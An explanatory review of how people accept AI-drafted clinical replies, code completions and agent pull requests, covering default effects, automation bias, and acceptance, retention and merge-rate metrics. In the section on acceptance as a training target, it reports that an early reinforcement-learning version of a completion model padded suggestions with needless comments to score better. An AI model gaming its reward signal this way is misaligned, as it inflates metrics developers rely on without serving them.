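# Pre-filled AI drafts and suggestions as defaults in writing, coding and clinical messaging

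## What a pre-filled draft is and how its acceptance is measured

A pre-filled draft is a complete text or code change that an AI system produces before the person responsible for it has written their own. Doctors in some hospitals now see a suggested reply beside a patient's message. Email programs and word processors propose the rest of a sentence, and coding tools propose the next line or rewrite a whole file. In all of these cases, the person can edit or discard the output, so companies, hospitals and researchers count how often people accept it and use the resulting percentages as evidence that the tools are useful.

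A high acceptance rate may mean that the output is good, but it may also reflect people's tendency to keep whatever is already there. Behavioural scientists studied this tendency with pension plans and organ-donor forms long before AI could draft text.

### What happens if the person does nothing

A default is what happens if a person does nothing, so the natural way to sort these tools is by what happens in each when the person does not act.

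An inline completion is greyed-out text or code that appears at the cursor. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied people writing short opinion pieces in an editor that showed a suggestion after the writer had paused for about two seconds. The writer could accept, edit or ignore it. If the writer doesn't accept a completion, it disappears, and the document contains only what the writer typed.

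Hospital software mostly works differently. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which the clinician sees the patient's message with the AI draft below it and chooses between using the draft and writing from scratch. If the clinician does nothing, the patient gets no answer. A clinician who wants to reply has to pick one of the two options, which behavioural scientists call a forced choice.

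Some tools skip that step and put the text straight into the reply box. The user still has to press "send", but they already intended to send a reply, and the draft will be included unless they remove it. A coding assistant that applies its change directly to the file goes a little further, because the program will run with the change until the programmer undoes it.

Only text already in the reply box and code already applied to the file are defaults in the strict sense, but there are decent reasons to expect people to treat completions and draft-or-blank screens as defaults too. One button on the hospital screen leads to a finished letter and the other to an empty box, so the options are unequal. The hospital's decision to install the tool also looks like a recommendation. Clinicians can read the draft before pressing either button, so even someone who starts from a blank box may have just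 read it. Inline completions seem to act as defaults because of when they appear. Bhat and colleagues report that writers often started judging a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own point, and felt in full control throughout because they could edit the text later.

### Three effects, one wrong dose

"Default effect", "anchoring" and "automation bias" are different things, though people use the terms interchangeably. A single example can show the difference. Suppose a patient newly diagnosed with high blood pressure asks how to start her tablets. Without a draft, her doctor would write 10 mg of lisinopril, a usual starting dose. The AI draft reads, "Start with 40 mg of lisinopril every morning before breakfast."

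The default effect is the increase in how often people choose an option when it is the default and its content is unchanged. Suppose 100 doctors find a sentence giving the wrong dose already in the reply box, and 30 send it. Another 100 have to click a button to see the same sentence, and 18 send it. The default effect is then 12 percentage points. The definition doesn't require the option to be a mistake. If the sentence gave the right dose, the same effect would benefit patients.

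Anchoring is the influence of a first value or text on a later judgement, even when the person revises or rejects that first version. Suppose a draft suggests a dose of 40 mg, and the doctor sees that this is too much and changes it to 20 mg. A log of her edits would show a caught error, but the patient would still get twice the 10 mg she would have chosen without the draft.

Automation bias means following a machine's output when one's own knowledge or other evidence would have shown it was wrong. A doctor shows this bias if she knows the usual starting dose, or has it on her screen, but sends a draft with 40 mg because the system suggested it. She could do the same with a draft she had requested, so automation bias doesn't require the draft to be pre-filled. It does require that she had evidence against the output. A junior doctor who had no way of knowing that 40 mg was too high would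 have made an error without showing automation bias.

A message that goes out with "40 mg" in it looks the same in the hospital's records whether the cause was the default effect, automation bias, anchoring or a doctor in a hurry. To isolate the default effect, researchers must vary whether the draft appears inside or outside the reply box. To isolate automation bias, they must vary the evidence against the draft or whether the doctor believes a machine wrote it. To detect anchoring, they must compare doctors who saw the draft with doctors who never did.

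### Why people keep defaults

Psychologists usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) sets them out and tests them against each other. People may infer that whoever set the default recommends it (implied endorsement). They may want to avoid the physical effort of changing the option or the mental effort of working out what they prefer. Or the default may become their reference point, so that they see it as something they already have and judge the alternatives as gains and losses relative to it.

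In the test, participants read that a contractor had renovated their home and fitted one type of light bulb, and that he would swap it for another type at no cost. When the efficient fluorescent bulb was installed, 20.2% chose the incandescent one; when the incandescent bulb was installed, 43.8% chose it. Participants listed their thoughts before choosing, and afterwards rated how much ease or the contractor's apparent wishes had influenced them. Neither rating predicted who kept the default, but the listed thoughts did. People listed more points in favour of whichever bulb was installed, and listed them earlier. Dinner and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people search memory, with reasons for the default coming first and crowding out reasons against it.

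This is good evidence that a reference point can matter. It is weaker evidence that effort doesn't, since people may not notice or admit that they chose something because it was easier, and switching took no effort in an imaginary renovation. Still, the mechanism extends naturally to drafts, because a doctor who starts by reading a finished reply will probably look first for what is right with it.

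The main source for the size of the default effect is a meta-analysis, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 58 comparisons from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Each comparison tested an opt-out arrangement, where the option holds unless the person declines it, against an opt-in one. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, this came to about 27 percentage points.

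The results vary widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant in the opposite direction. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between results goes beyond sampling error, was 98%. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger each of the three explanations. Defaults worked better where the coders saw more implied endorsement and where the default looked more like the status quo, though the status quo result weakened in a robustness check. Ease made no detectable difference. Adding these ratings and a list of study features to the model lowered I² only to 92%, so it remains mostly unknown why one default works and another fails.

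Differences in decision time may partly explain why the results on defaults vary. In *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), White and colleagues examined this variation in four experiments. Defaults were more powerful when people had little time to decide, and their advantage was trivial or absent when people had longer. If this also holds for text, a pre-filled draft has more influence on a clinician clearing a full inbox than on an unhurried novelist.

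Applying the 27-point average to AI drafts would be a mistake. Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded comparisons with forced choice, so their average does not directly apply to hospital screens that require a choice between a draft and a blank reply. The outcomes they studied were choices and amounts. People often accept part of a draft, which is not possible with a choice like becoming an organ donor. The null result for ease also may not hold for drafts, because opting out of a donor register can take one tick in a box, while rejecting a draft reply means writing a new reply.

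### Counting acceptances

Studies of AI output use several rates, and the trouble usually sits in the denominator.

The acceptance rate, a common measure for inline completions, is the share of suggestions shown that people accept. Retention is the share of accepted text that remains in the final version. A programmer who sees 200 completions in a day, accepts 60 and has deleted half of the accepted text by evening has an acceptance rate of 30% and a retention of 50%. A vendor can raise the acceptance rate by hiding the suggestions that people are least likely to accept, even if users behave the same way and no individual suggestion improves.

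When people can choose between an AI draft and a blank reply, the usual measure of acceptance is the use rate, the share of drafts or replies in which they chose to start from the draft. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks and counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked "start with draft". It reported a headline use rate of 20%, but the average clinician sent 79.3 replies, had a draft available for 59.4 of them and used 8.6, which is 14% of the replies with a draft and 11% of all replies.

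The 20% is an average of each clinician's own rate, so a doctor who used one of two drafts counts as 50% and weighs as much as a nurse who answered 200 messages. Among physicians and advanced practice practitioners in gastroenterology, the average rate was 24%, although they used about 1.1 drafts for every 12.9 available, or roughly 9%. Both methods are valid, but readers who see "20% of drafts" will probably take it as the share of all drafts used, rather than the rate for a typical clinician.

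A Dutch study found a similar range. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at the university hospital in Groningen. Clinicians began 529 of the replies from the draft, and 227 of those kept enough of its wording to pass a threshold.

| Study | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Drafts used | Replies with a draft, averaged over clinicians | 20% |
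| Garcia and colleagues | Drafts used | Replies with a draft, pooled | 14% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Drafts used | All replies | 11% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies begun from the draft | All replies | 58% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies above the wording threshold | Replies begun from the draft | 43% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies above the wording threshold | All replies | 25% |

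Groningen's clinicians used the draft in most replies, but three replies in four took little or nothing from it, so acceptance can truthfully be reported as high or low depending on what counts as use. Hu and colleagues list a study with a wider gap, in which clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, but only 2.6% with minimal or no editing.

### Measuring how much of a draft survives

Researchers compare the draft with the message that was sent, because a click on "start with draft" doesn't show what the clinician did next. Some use an overlap score, which counts matching words. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used two such scores, ROUGE-1, from research on automatic summarising, and BLEU-1, from research on machine translation. The "1" means that the scores match single words.

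Go back to the ten-word draft, "Start with 40 mg of lisinopril every morning before breakfast", and suppose that the doctor sends this instead: "Start with 10 mg of lisinopril every morning, and please call us next week if you feel dizzy or faint." That is 20 words. Seven of them also occur in the draft (start, with, mg, of, lisinopril, every, morning). ROUGE-1 recall asks what share of the draft survived:

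$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the draft}} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.70$$

BLEU-1 precision asks what share of the final reply matches the draft:

$$\text{BLEU-1 precision} = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reply}} = \frac{7}{20} = 0.35$$

So the doctor kept 70% of the draft, and 35% of her letter overlaps with the machine's. Both are correct.

*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) explains two further parts of BLEU. First, a repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference text, so writing "the the the" doesn't raise the score. Second, a brevity penalty applies when the text under test is shorter than the reference. If the two texts have c and r words respectively, the score is multiplied by e^(1 − r/c). In the example, the doctor's reply is the text under test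 and is longer than the draft, so there is no penalty. If a researcher swaps the two, precision becomes 7/10, the penalty is e^(−1), or about 0.37, and the score is 0.26. Because the choice of reference can change the score, a study that doesn't state it leaves out important information.

When a reply is shorter than the draft, its length limits recall, the share of the draft's words that the reply keeps. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) includes a 103-word draft for which the physician sent a 59-word reply. Even if all 59 words had come from the draft, recall could not have exceeded about 57%.

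The scores don't measure whether an edit mattered. If the doctor changes only "40" to "10", she prevents a fourfold overdose, and both scores are 0.90. If she writes "Take 40 mg lisinopril daily, first thing, on an empty stomach", recall drops to 0.30, but the patient still gets the wrong dose. Edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, has the same limitation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists it among the common measures in this field, along with message length. BLEU's designers wanted to measure how close a machine translation came to a professional human one, so a high score meant quality. Comparing a doctor's letter with a machine's draft involves no such trusted text, so a high score means only that the two are alike.

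Two measures in the Groningen data can also mislead. Replies that clinicians started from a blank box still had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.16 against the unused draft. Some of that overlap must be ordinary words that any two letters about the same complaint will share, and some may be phrases that the clinician had just read, but the score cannot separate them. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also report a percentage of "words adjusted", which they compute from the difference in length between draft and reply, so a clinician who replaced all 50 words of a draft with 50 others would have adjusted 0%.

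Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues set the threshold at a BLEU-1 of 0.1 and describe replies below it as having less than a 10% word match. Yet the 302 replies that clinicians began from the draft and that fell below this threshold had a median ROUGE-1 of 0.58 and a median BLEU-1 of 0.01. The drafts were about 50 words long and the replies about 37, so keeping 58% of a draft would mean keeping about 29 words, which is most of the reply. Medians don't combine exactly, but plain one-word precision would not be as low as 0.01 on such texts, whichever of them serves as the reference. One possible explanation is that the software computed standard BLEU, which also requires matching runs of two, three and four words and falls to almost zero when no run of four matches. If so, many of those 302 replies kept a good part of the draft's vocabulary, and the 25% in the table underestimates how often the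 draft affected the reply.

### Why a draft stays

Even if overlap were measured perfectly, the score would not distinguish between at least three reasons for keeping a sentence. The draft in Tai-Seale and colleagues, for example, ends by offering a further appointment. A physician might keep that offer because she agrees with it and would have written it herself, because she finds it slightly off but not worth the seconds it takes to fix, or because it is already there and she never asks whether the letter needs one.

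The share of people who send a draft can depend on its text and on how the tool presents it. To measure the effect of presence, a researcher would compare how often people send the same text when it is already in the box and when it is shown on request. To measure the effect of quality, they would compare good and poor texts presented in the same way. To separate the effort of removing a draft from its mere presence, they would keep the text and its place the same and vary how hard it is to remove, for instance by adding a key that clears the box. A use rate reported by a hospital or software company covers only one manner of presentation and whatever mixture of texts its model wrote, so it can't separate these effects. This is why experiments that keep the text fixed and change its presentation are so important on this question.

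A low acceptance rate does not prove that people were independent of the draft, because A(t, p) counts only those who sent the text. It leaves out a doctor who deleted "40 mg" and wrote "20", even if the draft influenced the new dose.

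## Code completions: how many are accepted and how many survive

Code editors log what happens to every AI suggestion, so programming has unusually detailed records of what people accept. Agents now write whole code changes, but GitHub still describes completion as the most widely used feature of Copilot, its coding assistant. In most of the published records, developers accept about 30% of the completions they see. In the most detailed record, developers changed or deleted more than half of what they accepted within ten minutes of accepting it.

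### From a pause in typing to a line in the log

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes how Copilot worked in August 2022. When the programmer paused, the editor sent part of the code written so far to a language model, which predicted what might come next. The prediction appeared at the cursor as grey text, and the programmer could press Tab to accept it or Escape to reject it. Typing anything that differed from the suggestion also counted as a rejection, whether or not the programmer had read it. Another shortcut let the programmer browse up to three alternatives. For each event, Copilot logged the time, the action, and some features of the preceding code and the suggestion.

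Most opportunities to suggest code never lead to a visible completion. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) counted as an opportunity any moment when Copilot's rules allowed a completion, which excluded, for example, the middle of a word. Copilot dropped a request if the developer had moved on before the model finished. Over four weeks, the average developer in the study had 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 completions and accepted 504, which is 27% of the completions shown and about 4% of the opportunities.

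JetBrains, which makes programming editors, also filters completions heavily. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), its cloud service shows only a third of the completions that still fit the code when the model finishes generating them. An acceptance rate therefore covers only the completions that the vendor has chosen to show.

### What early Copilot users kept

Ziegler and colleagues worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. The acceptance rate was 27%, higher than the 10% reported for IntelliCode Compose, an earlier completion system from Microsoft. They thought the tools' different kinds of completion, or perhaps their interfaces, explained the gap, but they tested neither idea. Survey respondents also had a slightly higher acceptance rate than Copilot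 users in general.

The study also checked each accepted completion after 30 seconds, two minutes, five minutes and ten minutes. It counted a completion as "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance from the original was below 33%.

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

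These figures are averages of each developer's own rate. Developers did most of their editing in the first half-minute, and the code changed slowly after that. Out of 100 completions shown, developers accepted about 27, of which 13 were intact after ten minutes and 20 were intact or nearly so. A nearly intact completion may still behave differently from the original, because an edit as small as changing "<" to "<=" can fix a loop or break it.

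Ziegler and colleagues tested which of these numbers best tracked how productive developers felt. They averaged answers to 12 survey statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", into one score. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with that score, at 0.24. The correlation was zero for the share of accepted completions still unchanged after ten minutes, and 0.04 for the share mostly unchanged.

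This surprised the researchers, who had expected retention to be the better measure. They suggest that a completion can be useful as a template to tinker with, even if little of it remains. That's plausible, but a developer who likes Copilot may both accept more completions and answer the survey more favorably, which would produce the same correlation. A correlation of 0.24 also accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the score.

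Developers can also feel more productive without working faster, and experiments disagree on whether Copilot speeds them up. Mozannar and colleagues cite one by GitHub, in which 95 developers had to write a web server and those with Copilot finished in 55.8% less time. They also cite one by Vaithilingam and colleagues, in which 24 participants clearly preferred Copilot but were not significantly faster with it.

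### Why acceptance rose over six months

*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) analysed logs from 934,533 Copilot users a year after the tool's general release. They accepted about 30% of suggestions on average, and the rate rose the longer they had used the tool. ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* reports rates of 28.9% in the first three months, 32.1% in the next three, and nearly 34% in the sixth month.

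Dohmke and colleagues think that developers learned to use Copilot and came to trust it. Another explanation may be that users who rarely accepted its suggestions quit, or that the model improved.

Suppose 50 developers accept 20% of suggestions and another 50 accept 38%, for an average of 29%. If 36 of the first group quit and everyone else accepts at the same rate as before, the average rises to 34%. The paper's appendix has some evidence against dropout as the explanation. In a regression that holds the number of suggestions constant, developers accepted more suggestions as days since first use increased. Dohmke and colleagues say that the result holds with individual fixed effects, which compare each developer with the same developer at other times. People who always accepted few suggestions can't cause a rise in that comparison by quitting. People might still quit because their own acceptance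 is falling, which fixed effects wouldn't correct for, and the appendix doesn't give the size of the effect with fixed effects included. Still, dropout is probably not the whole explanation.

Fixed effects cannot rule out better models as a cause of the increase. For any one developer, days since first use and the calendar date advance together, so the effect of a model upgrade looks the same as the effect of learning. GitHub did change the model at some point. Ziegler and colleagues describe a Copilot that ran on OpenAI's Codex, while Dohmke and colleagues describe one that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dohmke and colleagues partly credit "product improvements" for the increase but report no control for model version. They could have separated the two explanations by comparing new and long-standing users on the same date, when both groups had the same model.

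It's harder to tell learning from trust, because either can lead the same developer to accept more of the same tool's suggestions. If she has learned to write comments that produce better suggestions, the code she accepts should last at least as well as before. She should have to repair more of it later if she has only become more trusting, because she now accepts suggestions she would once have rejected. Retention of accepted code over the same six months would help distinguish the two, but Dohmke and colleagues don't report it.

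The same ambiguity affects their finding about experience. The fifth of developers who had been least active on GitHub before using Copilot accepted 31.9% of suggestions, against 26.2% for the most active fifth. Dohmke and colleagues conclude that less experienced developers benefit more, but these developers may accept more partly because they are worse at spotting bad suggestions. Activity on GitHub is also a rough measure of experience, because a veteran who had always worked on another platform would count as a beginner.

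The paper then treats the 30% acceptance rate as 30% of code contributed, and then as a 30% gain in productivity, which it uses to project up to $1.5 trillion in additional global output by 2030. These are three different quantities. For example, a developer who sees ten short suggestions a day and accepts three has written nearly all of her code herself.

### What predicts acceptance

If acceptance depended mainly on the quality of each suggestion, features of the suggestion should help predict it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared accepted and rejected suggestions on dozens of features, using about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers at a large technology company over six months. The study disregarded differences that were statistically insignificant or very small.

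The developer and the project mattered most to whether a suggestion was accepted. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had recently accepted many others, if their colleagues on the project had done the same, or if they had longer gaps between suggestions. Neither the length of a suggestion nor its similarity to the code before it made a difference that met the researchers' threshold.

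The time of day and the day of the week didn't matter either, which broadly agrees with what Ziegler and colleagues had found. American users in their study accepted 23.5% of completions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours, but the hour itself mattered very little once they accounted for when each person usually worked.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether a developer would accept each suggestion before it appeared. Its 12 inputs described the developer's history, the project's history and the version of the editor, but not the suggestion itself. The network was right 92% of the time on a dataset with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would be right half the time.

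This result shows that the same tool can have very different acceptance rates with different people. In the smaller study by Mozannar and colleagues, individual rates ran from 14.3% to 60.7%. The result doesn't show that developers accept out of habit, because the logs behind it don't measure whether a suggestion was correct or matched what the developer wanted. Jiang and colleagues say that this match is probably the most important factor. A developer with a high acceptance rate may do the kind of work that the model does well.

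The editor version was the only feature of the immediate situation that mattered, and developers accepted completions less often in newer versions. The company wouldn't disclose its model versions, but confirmed that newer editors generally came with newer models. It explained that the model had learned from older code and so fitted updated libraries less well. A change of version can therefore move acceptance in either direction, which is a reason to read the Copilot telemetry with caution.

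Published average acceptance rates have stayed close to 30% for years. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at the company ZoomInfo where developers accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions, and JetBrains puts its own rate at about 30%. The comparison is loose because the tools and users differ. Still, language models improved greatly over the same period, and acceptance should have risen much more if it directly measured their quality. The rate may have held steady because vendors use better models to attempt longer or harder completions.

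### Accepting first and checking later

Accepting a suggestion also doesn't reliably show that a developer has read and approved it. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers at their own organisation to complete a short coding task with Copilot. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at each point, using a list of 12 activities.

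Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Activities that exist only because of Copilot, such as checking its suggestions, waiting for them or writing prompts, made up about half of the session. The study had no comparison group working without Copilot, so it can't show whether this time replaced slower work or added to it.

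The programmers often accepted a suggestion without properly checking it, intending to check it later. Some did this to see the code in colour, since the editor shows suggestions in plain grey. Others were getting a function one line at a time and couldn't judge the first line until they had seen the rest. These suggestions were not longer on average than those they checked first. But the programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first.

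A programmer who presses Tab in order to read a suggestion in effect turns it into a default, because the code then stays in her file unless she removes it. Programmers went straight on to check the code after 53.2% of these early acceptances. In the other cases they did something else first, and the labels don't show how many of those suggestions they never checked.

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before they have finished checking it, and logs that end when they press Tab miss most of the checking. For these suggestions, the average checking time was 3.25 seconds up to acceptance and 15.21 seconds with later checking included. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that early acceptance inflates acceptance rates, and recommend measuring how many suggestions are still in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes.

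Measuring how much code survives would be an improvement, but code can survive for ten minutes because it's good or because nobody has looked at it. In the figures from Ziegler and colleagues, code changes slowly after the first half-minute. That is equally consistent with developers having checked the code and being satisfied, or having moved on to the next function without checking it.

### Acceptance as a training target

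These weaknesses matter more when a company trains its model to raise the acceptance rate. Companies have good reasons to try this, because each press of Tab or Escape is an easily collected judgement by someone who knows what the code is for, and automated tests can't capture everything that person wants. A model that learns from these judgements may interrupt less and suggest code that is easier to adapt. Ziegler and colleagues consider acceptance useful for comparing small changes to a model but advise against making it the only criterion.

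Their example is a tool that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves in turn. Suppose a developer sees ten whole suggestions and accepts three, a rate of 30%. If the tool splits them, she accepts six halves and rejects the first half of the other seven suggestions, whose second halves never appear. Her acceptance rate rises to 6 out of 13, or 46%, but her file contains the same code.

GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It began to optimise for other measures as well, including the number of characters that developers accept and keep. GitHub reports that the resulting model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. If the 12% is a relative gain, an acceptance rate of 30% would rise to 33.6%.

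Counting retained characters reduces the incentive to offer trivial suggestions, but the count can rise while the retention rate falls. Suppose a developer used to accept 100 characters an hour and keep 80, and with the new model accepts 128 and keeps 96. The developer keeps 20% more characters, but the retention rate has dropped from 80% to 75%. GitHub doesn't give an absolute retention rate, so readers can't compare the new model with the figures from 2022.

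The new target can also reward padding. GitHub says that an early version of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, led the model to write longer completions full of comments. Comments are notes for human readers that don't affect how a program runs, so a developer can leave a useless one in place without causing an immediate problem. GitHub added penalties for unnecessary commentary. It also tests whether the code in its benchmarks runs and has a second language model grade the completions, which should reveal some problems that acceptance and retention don't measure.

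Part of GitHub's gain may come from speed. The update also cut the delay before a suggestion appears by 35%, and a faster suggestion is more likely to arrive while the developer still wants it. GitHub doesn't separate this effect from that of better code.

Vendors can also change which suggestions they show without changing the model. Jiang and colleagues propose using their network to hide suggestions that a developer would probably reject, and *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* estimates that JetBrains could cut about two-thirds of its completions without much effect on users. Filtering would reduce useless interruptions, but a filter that relies on past acceptance will show sceptical developers fewer suggestions, including good ones, and give them fewer chances to find out that the model has improved. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions* cites a different approach by Oertel and colleagues,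 who encouraged developers to look beyond the first candidate. Those developers adopted better completions without becoming less productive.

### Do developers accept insecure code?

Security flaws are hard to catch when checking code, because insecure code usually runs normally. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. Most participants were students, and 15% were professionals.

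The table gives the share of participants in each group whose answer had no security mistakes.

| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, for example, one participant asked the assistant for a function that would refuse to open files outside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant produced code that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and the participant accepted it. The path "/safedir/../passwords" passes that check, but ".." means "go up one level", so the path points to a file outside the folder.

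The AI group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The control group had 14 people, so one person's result changes its percentages by about seven points. In simple comparisons, the groups differed significantly on particular mistakes, such as using a trivially weak cipher. A regression across all tasks gave a p-value of 0.056 for the effect of the assistant, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off, after controlling for programming experience, student status and security classes. None of the separate regressions for each task remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

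On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those with the assistant, participants who submitted insecure answers trusted it more. On the folder task, their trust averaged 4.0 on the survey's rating scale, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers. This may partly reflect automation bias and partly ignorance of how file paths work.

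Sandoval and colleagues ran a similar experiment, *Lost at C* (2022), and found much less cause for concern. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that they found only 10% more security bugs with the assistant than without it, and Perry and colleagues describe the result as inconclusive.

The choice of programming language probably explains a good part of the disagreement. Sandoval and colleagues studied only C, the one language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear harm. The assistant in Perry's study often answered the C task in JavaScript or Go, and participants never copied its output directly, so its code could do little damage. On the database task, by contrast, participants without security experience copied about a quarter of the outputs they received. Perry and colleagues also point out that *Lost at C* used a weaker model with fixed settings, whereas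 their own participants could adjust the settings and often did.

Both experiments used models from 2022, and later tools may make fewer mistakes. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

The experiment by Perry and colleagues is also limited as evidence about pre-filled text, because its assistant was in a separate panel. Participants had to write a query, read the answer and paste it into their code. None of the insecure code was there by default, so the default effect can't explain why people kept it.

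## Code changes written by agents: how much is merged and how much is revised

A developer describes a task to a coding agent in ordinary language. The agent reads the project and edits as many files as it needs, so the developer no longer has to paste in code. It also runs the tests and tries to fix what fails.

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, describe how AI coding tools have come to produce more code at a time. Early completion tools offered a few words or lines, later assistants wrote functions or files, and agents now write whole features. A developer who accepts a feature judges it as a whole, and may keep a clumsy part because the rest works.

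### Keep, undo or approve

In a code editor, the agent edits the developer's files directly. GitHub (2024) previewed this for Copilot with a feature that edited several files from one request. GitHub (2025) then labelled the review buttons "Keep" and "Undo" to better reflect what was happening. According to *Review and revert agent changes*, a guide for Microsoft's VS Code editor, developers can keep or undo a single edit, all edits in a file or every edit at once. Microsoft offers similar controls in Visual Studio, its larger programming environment.

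VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says that agents can save edits directly, whereas its *Reviewing and controlling agent changes* says that the editor saves nothing until the user accepts it. The guides may describe different versions. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the editor automatically keeps pending edits when the developer stages them (marks them for the next recorded version of the project). A developer who carries on working without explicitly accepting the edits will therefore keep the agent's code, so keeping it is the default.

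In a pull request, by contrast, the default works against the agent's code. A pull request asks the people who maintain a project to merge a change into the main version, and if they do nothing, the main version stays as it was. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of abandoned pull requests, most of them presumably written by people, in which contributors most often blamed silence from the maintainers.

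A developer may keep an agent's edits by default and then submit them as a pull request, which someone else has to approve. Studies of pull requests measure only the approval decision.

### How many pull requests projects merge

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between February and April 2025. They compared these with 567 that the same developers submitted to the same 157 open-source projects without marking them as AI-generated. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others.

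Some of that gap may come from timing, because Watanabe and colleagues had to go back as far as April 2024 to find enough human-written requests. Of the 238 human-written requests from the same weeks as the Claude Code requests, 87.0% were merged. The remaining gap of three points could easily be chance in samples of this size.

Li and colleagues found much lower merge rates in AIDev, their dataset of pull requests by five coding agents. The first version had 456,535 pull requests, and *AIDev* (2026) describes a later version with 932,791. Li and colleagues used 7,122 agent requests from popular projects for their comparison with human work. They divided the number of merged requests by the total, apparently including requests still awaiting a decision, which Watanabe and colleagues had left out.

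*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also excludes undecided pull requests. It covers 9,428 closed agent pull requests from Python projects up to November 2025. The caption explaining its "AM" column is garbled, so the table below assumes that the column gives the number merged. The table also recalculates the AIDev rates without undecided requests.

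| Who wrote the request | Li and colleagues, all requests | Li and colleagues, decided only | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, decided only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 77% | 83% | – |
| OpenAI Codex | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 62% | 76% |
| Cursor | 51% | 71% | 54% |
| Devin | 49% | 50% | 38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38% | 54% | 69% |

Removing undecided requests narrows the gap with humans for every agent except Devin, but doesn't close it. It also explains only part of the difference between the two Claude Code figures, 83.8% and 53%. The rest may come from the choice of projects, or from chance, because Li and colleagues had only 101 Claude Code requests.

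The last column also shows that an average across agents is not very informative. Projects merged 77% of all the requests in that study, but Codex had written almost two-thirds of them. Without Codex, the rate is about 55%.

Merge rates also depend on when each tool opens the pull request. Li and colleagues measured Copilot's working time from when it opened the pull request to when it finished the work, so its failed attempts also appear as pull requests. Developers mostly run Claude Code and Cursor on their own machines, where they can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. An agent can therefore have a higher merge rate because its users filter its work first.

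### How much changes before the merge

Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as merged without revision if it contained a single commit (one recorded set of changes). By that measure, 54.9% of the accepted Claude Code requests were merged without revision, compared with 58.5% of the accepted human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of every 100 Claude Code requests with a decision, about 46 were merged without revision, 38 were merged after revision and 16 were not merged.

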